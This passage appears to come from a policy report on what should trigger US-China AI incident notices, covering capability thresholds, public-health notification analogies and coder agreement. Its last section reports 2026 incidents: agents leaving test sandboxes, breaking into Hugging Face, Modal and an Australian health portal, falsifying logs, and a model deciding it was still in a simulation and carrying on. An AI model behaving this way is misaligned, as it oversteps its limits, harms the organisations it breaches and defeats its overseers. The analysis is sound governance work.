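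Armed forces have strong reasons to reject this trigger. An adversary notified that a warning system has failed learns when a surprise attack would be most likely to succeed, and any notice would reveal where the military uses AI. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a limited form of this risk in 1971, when they agreed to report signs of interference with their warning systems. By then they had spent years preparing for nuclear war with each other and could describe the failures they feared.

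The equivalent work on AI has barely begun. Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American officials responding to a crisis over advanced AI. Similar joint exercises with Chinese participants could supply some of the missing scenarios. Until those scenarios exist, the two governments might do better to handle military failures through the separate talks on military crisis communications, whose staff have the necessary clearances and can reach the commanders.

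### A model that crosses a capability threshold

> An illustrative clause could read, "A party shall notify the other if a developer in its territory concludes, or can no longer rule out, that a model has reached an agreed threshold of ability to help with a biological attack or carry out a cyberattack."

Developers already use such findings to decide when a model needs stronger protection, even though nothing has gone wrong and the model may never have left the company's test environment. The dated record of that decision would satisfy the draft.

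OpenAI's rules are called the Preparedness Framework. The company first published it in December 2023 and uses it to track biological, chemical and cyber abilities as well as AI self-improvement. The framework has a "High" threshold and, above it, a "Critical" one. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help;
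- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, when a person has given it only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later.

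OpenAI based the designation on a combination of test scores and expert opinion, and no single score decided it. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then watched it break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI also had to use its own judgement about what counted as "many" systems and "hardened" targets when assessing its own product.

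The date of a notice would have depended heavily on a few words in the trigger.

| Wording of the trigger | Date on which Astra would have met it | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot rule out the threshold | 6 August | 28 days |
| The developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold | By 1 September | At least 2 days |
| The developer releases a model above the threshold | 3 September | None |

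The first wording gives defenders time to act but causes some false alarms about models that turn out to be less capable. That tradeoff seems reasonable. Under the second wording, a developer could delay the notice by running more tests. In this case the notice would have added little, because OpenAI published its findings and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported them the same day. A capability trigger would matter more for a model that a company used only internally and did not announce.

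A capability finding is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only at the High level, yet it took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. In a later simulation based on that attack, with the usual safeguards removed, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while the more capable Astra never tried. These figures are OpenAI's own, and Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently under test. Even so, a trigger set at the Critical level would have produced a notice about Astra but not about Sol, so capability findings cannot replace a trigger for intrusions.

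### A common measure of capability

A shared trigger would also need a shared threshold, but each developer has written its own. In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards for the industry. They want evolving limits on how far the most capable AI may exceed human intelligence. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be how well people can monitor what a model is doing. The proposal followed a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of AI progress, according to Anews.

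OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the text has N pieces and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of pᵢ each time, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model might reach 4. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number, which makes it attractive for an agreement.

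Perplexity would make a poor trigger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at finding software flaws without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

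The proposal is about restraint by companies. It leaves open what governments would do and was not written for an incident channel. But if developers in both countries adopted common thresholds, the governments could refer to them in a trigger, just as nuclear notices rely on the emergency classes that plant operators declare. Chinese officials might already be familiar with the idea. Thorbecke reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether this could outrun human control.

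### Early warning against a revealed lead

The main argument for reporting capability findings is that it gives defenders more time. They may have only hours to act after a notice about a stolen model or a stray agent. A notice in early August about Astra's abilities would have given them four weeks. In that time, a government could have told hospitals and power companies to install overdue security updates, and asked its own developers how close they were to building something similar.

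Reporting could also encourage mutual restraint. OpenAI complained in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Governments face much the same problem. Each might be more willing to let its companies slow down if it knew that the other's companies had reached the same threshold and were taking precautions.

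Opponents can answer that a capability notice would reveal a laboratory's progress to a competitor. Beijing would learn what an American laboratory can do and when it first did it, and Chinese analysts could work out how far behind their own companies were. Intelligence services would learn which company's weights were worth stealing. OpenAI called its own perplexity figures competitively sensitive, though it published them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to The Straits Times.

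A notice meant to calm the AI race could also speed it up. Huawei's Xu suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worry Americans. An official notice that an American model had crossed a new threshold might strengthen that view in Beijing. China would have its own problem with reporting, because a notice could reveal either that it was still behind or that it had made an unexpected leap.

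A notice about a model that its developer is about to sell gives away little, because the secret will be out within weeks. A notice about a model that the developer intends to keep for internal research might reveal the most valuable fact the company has. Unfortunately, the other side would hear nothing about such a model without a notice.

A notice could state which kind of ability has crossed the threshold and which kinds of system need protection, while leaving out the most sensitive details, such as the developer's name and test scores. It should not describe unrepaired flaws, because the receiving government could exploit them. Reporting such flaws to the software's maintainers is safer, as OpenAI did with the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found. Even if a notice didn't name the developer, though, the receiving government would soon work out which one it was, because each country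 has only a handful of frontier developers.

The dialogue's regular meetings look like a better place for capability findings than the alert channel, at least at first. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Officials could start with models already on sale, explaining what the developers had found and which protections they had added. This would reveal very little, and it would help officials learn whether the label "Critical", as used in California, has any equivalent in Beijing or Hangzhou.

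## How precisely can a trigger be written, and do assessors then agree?

Two officials will usually apply a trigger the same way if it names an event they can recognise, such as a stolen file or an agent on a foreign server. Trained people often disagree when a trigger depends on how serious an event is or might become. The best evidence comes from public health, where researchers asked national offices around the world to judge the same ten invented events. The offices mostly agreed about the obvious emergencies and split almost evenly over the doubtful cases. Studies of people classifying AI incidents are much smaller, but most also found disagreement about harm.

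### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ largely in when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers have to decide this in advance for a rule, but they can leave it to whoever later applies a standard. He concluded that rules tend to be worth the extra effort of writing them when the same situation comes up often.

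An official has to apply a notification trigger within hours, during an emergency, and no judge will settle what the words mean. That is a good reason to specify more precisely in advance what must be reported, even though catastrophic AI incidents are rare and varied, which on Kaplow's reasoning might favor a standard over a rule.

A fixed rule lets a party avoid reporting incidents that fall just short of it. If the trigger is a hospital closure of more than 24 hours, a government can keep quiet about one that lasted 23, or argue that a longer one does not count because a single ward reopened in the evening. A rule also misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. A standard avoids both problems, but each side can interpret it in its own favour.

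The standard of "materially increased risk" in the American state laws needs a lot of interpretation. Suppose an episode of deception raises a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this year from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The increase seems material if described as tenfold, but not if described as less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the laws' phrase gives no guidance on which comparison to use. Few developers could defend either estimate in the first place.

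Drafters could replace each of the vaguest phrases with an illustrative rule, but every replacement would miss something.

| Phrase | A rule that could replace it | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant" uninstructed actions | The agent entered a computer system that was not on its permitted list | An agent that stays on permitted systems and persuades an employee to send money |
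| "Materially increased" risk | The developer stopped a training run or withdrew a model because of the event | A developer that carries on regardless |
| "Loss of control" | The agent kept acting for 30 minutes after the operator tried to stop it | An agent that nobody tried to stop, because nobody had noticed it |

The replacement for "materially increased risk" would also let a company avoid a report by not pausing. The replacement for "significant" looks the most promising. Two engineers reading the same logs would probably agree on whether an agent had entered a system, and the operator would have to write the permitted list before anything went wrong.

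### Causes, totals and early estimates

Even a carefully worded trigger can be hard to apply when the facts are unclear, such as whether an AI system caused the harm. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns in its training slides that people can need weeks to understand why an AI system failed. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop also said that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators cannot always reproduce what it did.

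Even complete logs would not settle how much the AI system contributed. Suppose a criminal gets attack code from a Chinese model, buys stolen passwords from an American forum and hires a programmer to combine them, and the resulting attack closes a hospital for two days. Nobody can say whether he would have managed without the model. A trigger could avoid this question by covering any attack that involved an AI system, but criminals use AI for so many routine tasks that it might soon cover most serious cyberattacks.

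A damage threshold can also be unclear when one fault causes many small losses. If a fault in a popular agent cost 30,000 firms $50,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, well above California's threshold. But California's definition refers to a single incident, and the developer's lawyers could argue that there had been 30,000. A bilateral trigger would need a rule for combining events, such as counting them as one incident if they involve the same model and the same fault and occur within 30 days.

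Officials can also add up only harms measured in the same unit, such as deaths, dollars or hours without power. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a data set that gives every incident 30 severity ratings, one each for the direct, indirect and inferred effects of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. These ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents without measuring the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so officials cannot treat two incidents rated 2 as equal to one rated 4.

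The Fukushima accident shows how poor early estimates of damage can be, even with good instruments and long-established definitions. Nuclear regulators rate accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs up to Level 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and regulators then changed their ratings of the accident several times.

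| Date in 2011 | Rating |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Japan's regulator rates the accident at one reactor at Level 4 |
| 15 March | The head of France's nuclear safety authority puts the accident at Level 6 |
| 18 March | Japan rates three reactors separately, each at Level 5 |
| 12 April | Japan treats the three reactors as a single event and rates it at Level 7, the same as Chernobyl |

The rating jumped in April because Japanese officials had better estimates of the release and had decided to add the reactors' releases together, though most of the radioactive material had escaped in March. Two Japanese agencies still disagreed about the total, estimating 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), but either figure meant Level 7, which starts at several tens of thousands. When thresholds are a factor of ten apart, even quite inaccurate measurements can give the right rating.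 An AI trigger based on money or machines could use the same spacing.

Smaller events can be hard to rate too. When a tank at the same site leaked about 300 tonnes of contaminated water in August 2013, Japan's regulator rated the leak Level 1 and raised it to Level 3 within days.

The event scale is a tool for explaining accidents to the public, and a government does not have to settle on a rating before it warns its neighbours under the Early Notification Convention. An AI agreement should probably also keep severity ratings separate from the duty to notify. If officials had to agree on a severity level before sending a warning, they could take a month to report an accident like Fukushima.

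### How likely must serious harm be?

Officials will be uncertain whether an event is serious, so drafters need some idea of how much uncertainty should justify withholding a notice. A government can err by staying silent about an event that proves serious, which causes a loss M, or by sending a notice about one that proves harmless, which causes a loss F. Let p be the probability that the event is serious.

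- Staying silent costs p × M on average.
- Sending a notice costs (1 − p) × F on average.

A notice is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F. Collecting the terms in p gives p(F + M) > F, so the government should notify when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning does 99 times as much harm as a needless one, the threshold for reporting is a probability of 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. The government should then report an event even if it is 98 per cent sure that nothing serious has happened.

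M should include only the damage that a warning could have prevented. If the notice would arrive too late to help anyone, M is small and the threshold rises. The formula also assumes that one party suffers both F and M, which is less realistic. The sender suffers most of F, in embarrassment and revealed secrets, while the other country suffers most of M. A government that gave foreign damage a tenth of its true weight would use 9.9 in place of 99 and wait until the probability reached about 9 per cent. This is a strong argument for fixing the threshold in the agreement rather than leaving it to the sender.

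A low threshold produces many false alarms when serious events are rare. In a hypothetical year, developers in one country record 1,000 candidate events, of which 5 are serious. Officials flag 90 per cent of the serious ones and mistakenly flag 5 per cent of the other 995.

| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials send a notice | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| Officials stay silent | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |

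The other side receives about 54 notices, of which 4 or 5 concern serious events and the rest are false alarms. The officials judged 95 per cent of the harmless events correctly, but there were so many harmless events that the 5 per cent they misjudged outnumber the serious ones.

Given these losses, sending all 54 notices is still worthwhile, because each flagged event has about an 8 per cent chance of being serious, well above the 1 per cent threshold. If one needless notice counts as a loss of 1 unit, the yearly loss would be 495 units from reporting nothing, 995 from reporting all 1,000 events, and about 99 from reporting only the flagged events.

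That calculation assumes that the fiftieth needless notice does no more harm than the first. In practice, duty officers who have read many false alarms in a row may open a real warning too late to act on it. The parties could reduce this problem by marking each notice as urgent or routine.

Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent chance on the first night of an incident, so it would make little sense to put the percentage in the trigger. Drafters could use the percentage to choose which facts should require a notice, but a duty officer needs questions that somebody can answer from the evidence at hand.

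### Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations

The best-tested set of such questions comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. Governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about any event in their territory that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". Officials use a decision instrument in Annex 2 to decide whether an event qualifies. The current text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The United States rejected those amendments, but the instrument's basic design dates from 2005.

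Annex 2 lists four diseases for which a single case requires a notice: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, influenza caused by a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For everything else, officials answer four questions and must notify if at least two answers are yes.

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
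- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

"Serious" and "significant" are standards, but Annex 2 breaks the four questions into eleven smaller ones and adds examples. Cases among health staff, for instance, suggest a serious impact. Officials should see a risk of travel or trade restrictions if foreign officials or international media have asked for information, which the press office can easily confirm.

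The flowchart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* also has a middle category of diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, that officials must always assess using the four questions but do not automatically have to report. If officials answer yes to fewer than two questions, the next step is to reassess the event when they know more.

Governments can also consult WHO about an event when they lack the information to complete the instrument. The amendments changed the 2005 wording from "may" to "should", as the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. An AI channel could offer a similar option for the many cases in which a developer has seen something strange but does not yet know what it means.

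The Regulations set time limits for each stage.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| National officials assess a report of an urgent event | 48 hours |
| The government notifies WHO once it has assessed the event | 24 hours |
| The government gives a first reply when WHO asks about an event | 24 hours |
| The government reports evidence of a risk outside its territory, such as an infected traveller | 24 hours, as far as practicable |

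A government that keeps to these limits can therefore take 72 hours after a report reaches the national level. Local health workers must pass reports upwards "immediately", but the Regulations do not specify a number of hours. In *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006), Baker and Fidler expected most delays to arise at the local and intermediate levels. In an AI reporting channel, a company's own engineers would have much the same role as local health workers.

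### Do national officials reach the same decision?

Under the Regulations, each country has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues' *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011) reports a survey in which 193 of these offices were sent ten short descriptions of invented events. The events included a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers, drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic, a moderate rise in dengue cases, and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 offices answered. They said whether each event met each of the four criteria and whether the Regulations required a notice.

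Seven public health experts answered the same questions separately. The researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

| Type of event | Offices that gave the most common answer (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Six events that most offices would notify | 80% | 76–91% |
| The other four events | 55% | 54–60% |

On the four doubtful events, a government could hardly have predicted what another would do. The offices also leaned towards reporting, typically recognising four of the five events that the experts would notify but only two of the four that the experts would not. Under the threshold formula, it is right to err towards reporting.

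The offices did not all agree even on an event from the always-notify list. One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which requires a notice whatever the answers to the four questions. No more than 91 per cent of offices said that any one event required a notice, so at least 9 per cent did not say so about the polio case. Every office had to answer the four questions in the questionnaire for polio too, which may have confused some of them.

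The rule that two yes answers require a notice was clear, but 64 per cent of the offices broke it at least once. In 15 per cent of all assessments, the office's decision did not follow from its own answers. These departures seem to have helped, because if the offices had applied the rule strictly, they would have reported more of the events that the experts considered harmless, without catching significantly more of the serious ones. This may be because the questions were too broad and the offices' judgement partly made up for it.

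Offices disagreed most about international spread. They split almost evenly on a question in ten of 36 cases, and half of those cases concerned spread. Some may have read "significant risk" as an imminent threat, and others as any real possibility. The experts were not much more certain, reaching no clear majority on nine of the 36 cases, and they could not agree whether the foot-and-mouth outbreak required a notice.

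Offices agreed with the experts slightly more if they were in richer countries or used Annex 2 more often, but the two factors together explained only 15 per cent of the variation. Regular practice might therefore help an AI channel's staff, though probably not much.

This was a paper exercise, and respondents may have thought that a needless notice looked better than a missed one. It also left out politics, since a focal point that chose "notify" on the questionnaire did not have to justify that choice to a trade minister.

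For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) asked 133 focal points about their work. Almost all found Annex 2 useful, and 89 per cent thought the 24-hour limit reasonable. But 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. About a quarter worried that early contact with WHO might alarm their own government unnecessarily, and slightly more feared needless media attention.

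Half of the focal points wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and two-thirds wanted more worked examples. They also found Annex 2 much less suitable for events other than human diseases. While 88 per cent considered it fully relevant to smallpox, only 45 per cent said the same for chemical contamination and 27 per cent for animal diseases. An AI instrument written for rogue agents could suit stolen model weights or military malfunctions just as poorly.

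Specialists can also misread the instrument. In their introduction, Anema and colleagues list cholera, plague and yellow fever among the diseases that require automatic notification, but Annex 2 only requires officials to assess them using the four questions.

### How the questions perform on real events

Every office could give the same wrong answer, so agreement does not prove accuracy. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the four questions on 175 real events. An investigator answered the questions using only what people knew at the time. Three outside experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

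| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 required a notice | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2 did not require a notice | 2 | 49 |

The instrument caught 44 of the 46 important events, or 96 per cent. It also flagged 80 of the 129 unimportant ones, so nearly two-thirds of the notices would have been unnecessary. Edelstein and colleagues considered this an acceptable trade-off while governments sent few notices, but warned that it could become a problem if they sent more.

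The results for individual questions are more useful for drafting an AI trigger. The investigator and the experts agreed on seriousness in only 50 per cent of events, about the rate expected from a coin toss. They agreed on whether the event was unusual in 58 per cent, on international spread in 81 per cent, and on travel or trade restrictions in 96 per cent. The last figure may be less impressive than it looks, because if few of these events led to restrictions, an investigator could usually have been right by expecting none.

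The good result for spread and the focal points' disagreement about it can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. One person applying a consistent reading of "significant risk" can predict spread fairly well, even if 142 offices with different readings disagree with one another.

In real outbreaks, the interpretation of Annex 2 is only one source of delay. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* examined 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. Over those years, countries detected outbreaks faster but notified them more slowly. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 WHO reports from 2003 to July 2009 with ProMED-mail, an independent email service for outbreak news. ProMED-mail was about four days ahead on average. The comparison uses WHO's publication dates, so it does not show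 how promptly governments told WHO. Part of the period also came before the current Regulations took effect in 2007.

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013. Ebola is one of the diseases that must always go through the four questions, but nobody identified it until March 2014 because doctors there did not expect it. Listing an event by name helps only once someone recognises it. WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, so a timely notice would not have guaranteed a timely response.

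The start of the COVID-19 pandemic tested the general questions. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found an online statement by health officials in Wuhan, China, about a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. WHO asked China about it on 1 January and received information on 3 January, although the Regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply. The wording of the questions does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because the cluster was plainly unusual and some patients were severely ill, so officials could have answered yes to two questions without knowing anything about the virus.

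Governments nevertheless changed it. Under the 2024 amendments, officials must also apply the questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. Naming the kind of event that caused the last disaster is sensible, but drafters of an AI list will have few disasters to learn from. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* separates a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to report one. Better questions can help with capacity, but they do little to make an unwilling government report.

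### Do people agree when they classify AI incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether officials from two governments would report the same AI incidents. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who sort incidents for databases. They measure agreement between two coders with a coefficient called kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

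*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents in which an AI system harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. Coders independently labelled a random sample of 150. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for how the system had failed. It was lowest, at 0.58, for whether the incident carried a credible worst-case risk. If coders would have agreed half the time by chance, 0.58 would mean that they disagreed on about one incident in five.

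The worst-case question is the closest to the judgment a precursor trigger requires, so its low score is discouraging. These coders also worked from written reports and had no national interest at stake. An American official judging an American company's accident would have less information in the first hours and more reason to hope for the best.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) describes a trial in which three of its authors used a system for classifying AI security incidents to label five incidents. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, and they disagreed most about harm. Two of them knew much less about the subject than the third, so better guidance might have helped. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) found that definitions and examples reduced variation between coders without removing it, partly because coders bring different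 cultural and personal experience. Coders for a US-China channel would also differ in their cultural and personal experience.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in measuring AI systems, did find perfect agreement. Using only the definitions, an engineer at Meta sorted 20 incidents into six classes and matched the author's labels every time. But 20 incidents are very few, only two people took part, and the engineer has a disclosed connection to the work. The classes also describe what kind of failure occurred, which may be easier to agree on than how bad it was.

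Assessors disagree partly because definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. Two careful assessors, one using each kind of definition, would classify every near-miss differently.

### What an AI version would ask

An AI instrument could copy the structure of Annex 2. Its always-notify list would contain events that engineers can confirm from records, as a laboratory can confirm smallpox. Two events from the earlier illustrative drafts would fit: the theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights, and an agent's entry into the other country's systems when nobody has shown who ordered it.

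Each entry would need a written case definition, like those for the four diseases. "Enters", for example, could mean that the agent ran a command or read a file on the system, so a failed login would not count.

A middle list could name events that always require an assessment. National Law Review reports that the October 2026 federal guidance pays particular attention to ways an agent might persist after its operator tries to remove it, such as planting code that reopens access later or running where nobody monitors it. An attempt at either, even a failed one, would be a reasonable candidate for this list. Other events would go straight to four questions, which might look like this.

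| Question | Facts that would support a yes | What the health studies predict |
|---|---|---|
| Has the event caused serious harm, or could it? | A death, a closed hospital, or an agent that the operator cannot stop | Poor early judgements, since predictions of seriousness were right only half the time |
| Was the system's behaviour unexpected? | The developer's own tests had never shown it | Disagreement, particularly about behaviour that is becoming common |
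| Could the event reach the other country? | Foreign addresses in the agent's logs, or a copy of the model outside the developer's control | Disagreement about "could", but better agreement if the question is limited to what the logs show |
| Could the other side mistake the event for an attack, or retaliate? | The affected system belongs to a government, or foreign officials have already asked about it | Answers that depend on politics, as with trade restrictions |

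Requiring a notice whenever two answers are yes would probably work badly here. Many mistakes by frontier agents are new to someone, and nearly all of these agents run on machines with some connection to the internet, so officials could answer yes to the questions about unexpected behaviour and foreign reach for many trivial events.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 5 of 1,000 events are serious, and that the AI instrument performs as Annex 2 did on the 175 historical events. It would catch nearly all 5 but also flag about 617 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of some 620 notices would be serious. Using the same costs as before, the notices and the rare misses would cost about 639 units a year, more than the 495 units for reporting nothing. Annex 2 looked acceptable in its own test partly because a quarter of the events were important, so it could not simply be copied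 for AI incidents if only one in 200 is important.

Requiring a yes to the question about serious harm and to one other question would reduce the number of notices. It would also rely more on the judgement that people make worst, so the examples under the serious-harm question would have to be as factual as possible. It is much easier to establish whether the operator can stop the agent than how much damage the agent might eventually do. The always-notify list would still cover an agent that was inside a foreign ministry's network but had not yet harmed anyone.

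The two governments could test a draft by repeating the 2011 exercise with invented AI incidents. Officials in Washington and Beijing would answer separately and then compare their decisions, without having to reveal anything about a real company. Ten incidents would be enough to show which words they read differently. Measuring the instrument's accuracy would take far more, since Edelstein and colleagues calculated that they needed 160 events to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

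## Would the AI incidents of 2026 have required a notice?

In 2026 several American developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers or had sent false or unwanted material to public authorities. These cases allow a rough test of the candidate triggers. A trigger set at the harm threshold in California's SB 53 would not have required a notice for any of them. The federal definition of a control incident would have covered most. A trigger for cross-border intrusions would clearly have covered one, in Australia. None of the named victims is Chinese, so under the narrowest draft the United States would have had nothing to report to China.

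### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most serious intrusion began during a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test environment should have had no open route to the internet, but the agents got out. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 "workers" in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's machines.

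A research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards. The agents used the account of a customer of a second company that OpenAI did not name, and broke into a customer's workspace on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI described all this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. In a shorter summary, it called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

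Nobody was hurt, and a loss of more than $1 billion is hardly plausible, so a harm trigger would not have applied. It is less clear whether SB 53's deception clause would have. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The exemption for deception tests would probably not have applied, since this test measured hacking. OpenAI's lawyers would still have had to decide whether the false logs deceived OpenAI and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

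The federal definition is much easier to apply. The agents got past controls that OpenAI had set to keep them off the internet, and nobody told them to. OpenAI had instructed them to hack the targets in the exercise, but Hugging Face was not one of those targets.

Hugging Face is an American company, so the draft trigger for entry into "the other's territory" would not have applied. Triolo's version would have applied, because it covers unauthorised access in either country. The draft looks a little too narrow, because developers worldwide, including Chinese ones, keep files on Hugging Face, and a Chinese company with private data there would want to know about a break-in wherever the servers were. Drafters could extend the clause to cover data belonging to the other country's companies.

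### The signs that came first

A control trigger would also have applied much earlier. By 26 May, 46 days before an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines, agents in a training run had reached the internet through an internal OpenAI service. One of OpenAI's teams noticed disallowed internet access at around that time. Also on 26 May, other agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has not linked this to the July attack.

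More signs followed on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the internal service. They took the service offline and fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

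The federal definition probably would not have produced a notice in May. Someone has to understand the whole situation to call an action "significant", and the leaders of incident response did not yet know that the agents were leaving each other messages, or why it mattered. The team that noticed could more easily have applied a narrower condition, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that forbids it.

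I doubt that Chinese officials could have done much with such a notice, though. They would have learned that an American company's agents kept getting online during training, but not which systems to protect. A notice would have been more useful around 11 July, when the agents were inside another company's network and still spreading.

### An Australian health portal

The Australian case is the closest real equivalent of the hypothetical Chinese hospital. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. VOA reported that the Australian government said the agent had breached a health data portal, and TechRadar listed Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, among the victims. OpenAI told the Australians almost three months later.

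There is no sign that the breach injured anyone, but it would still count as a control incident unless somebody had told the agent to open the files. A cross-border access trigger would have required a notice even if OpenAI never worked out why the agent opened them. But the notice would have gone to Canberra. The US-China channel does not clearly cover an incident in a third country, even when the same agent could easily have reached a Chinese portal next.

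### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and Anthropic did not name them or their countries.

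| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used a security company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
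| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

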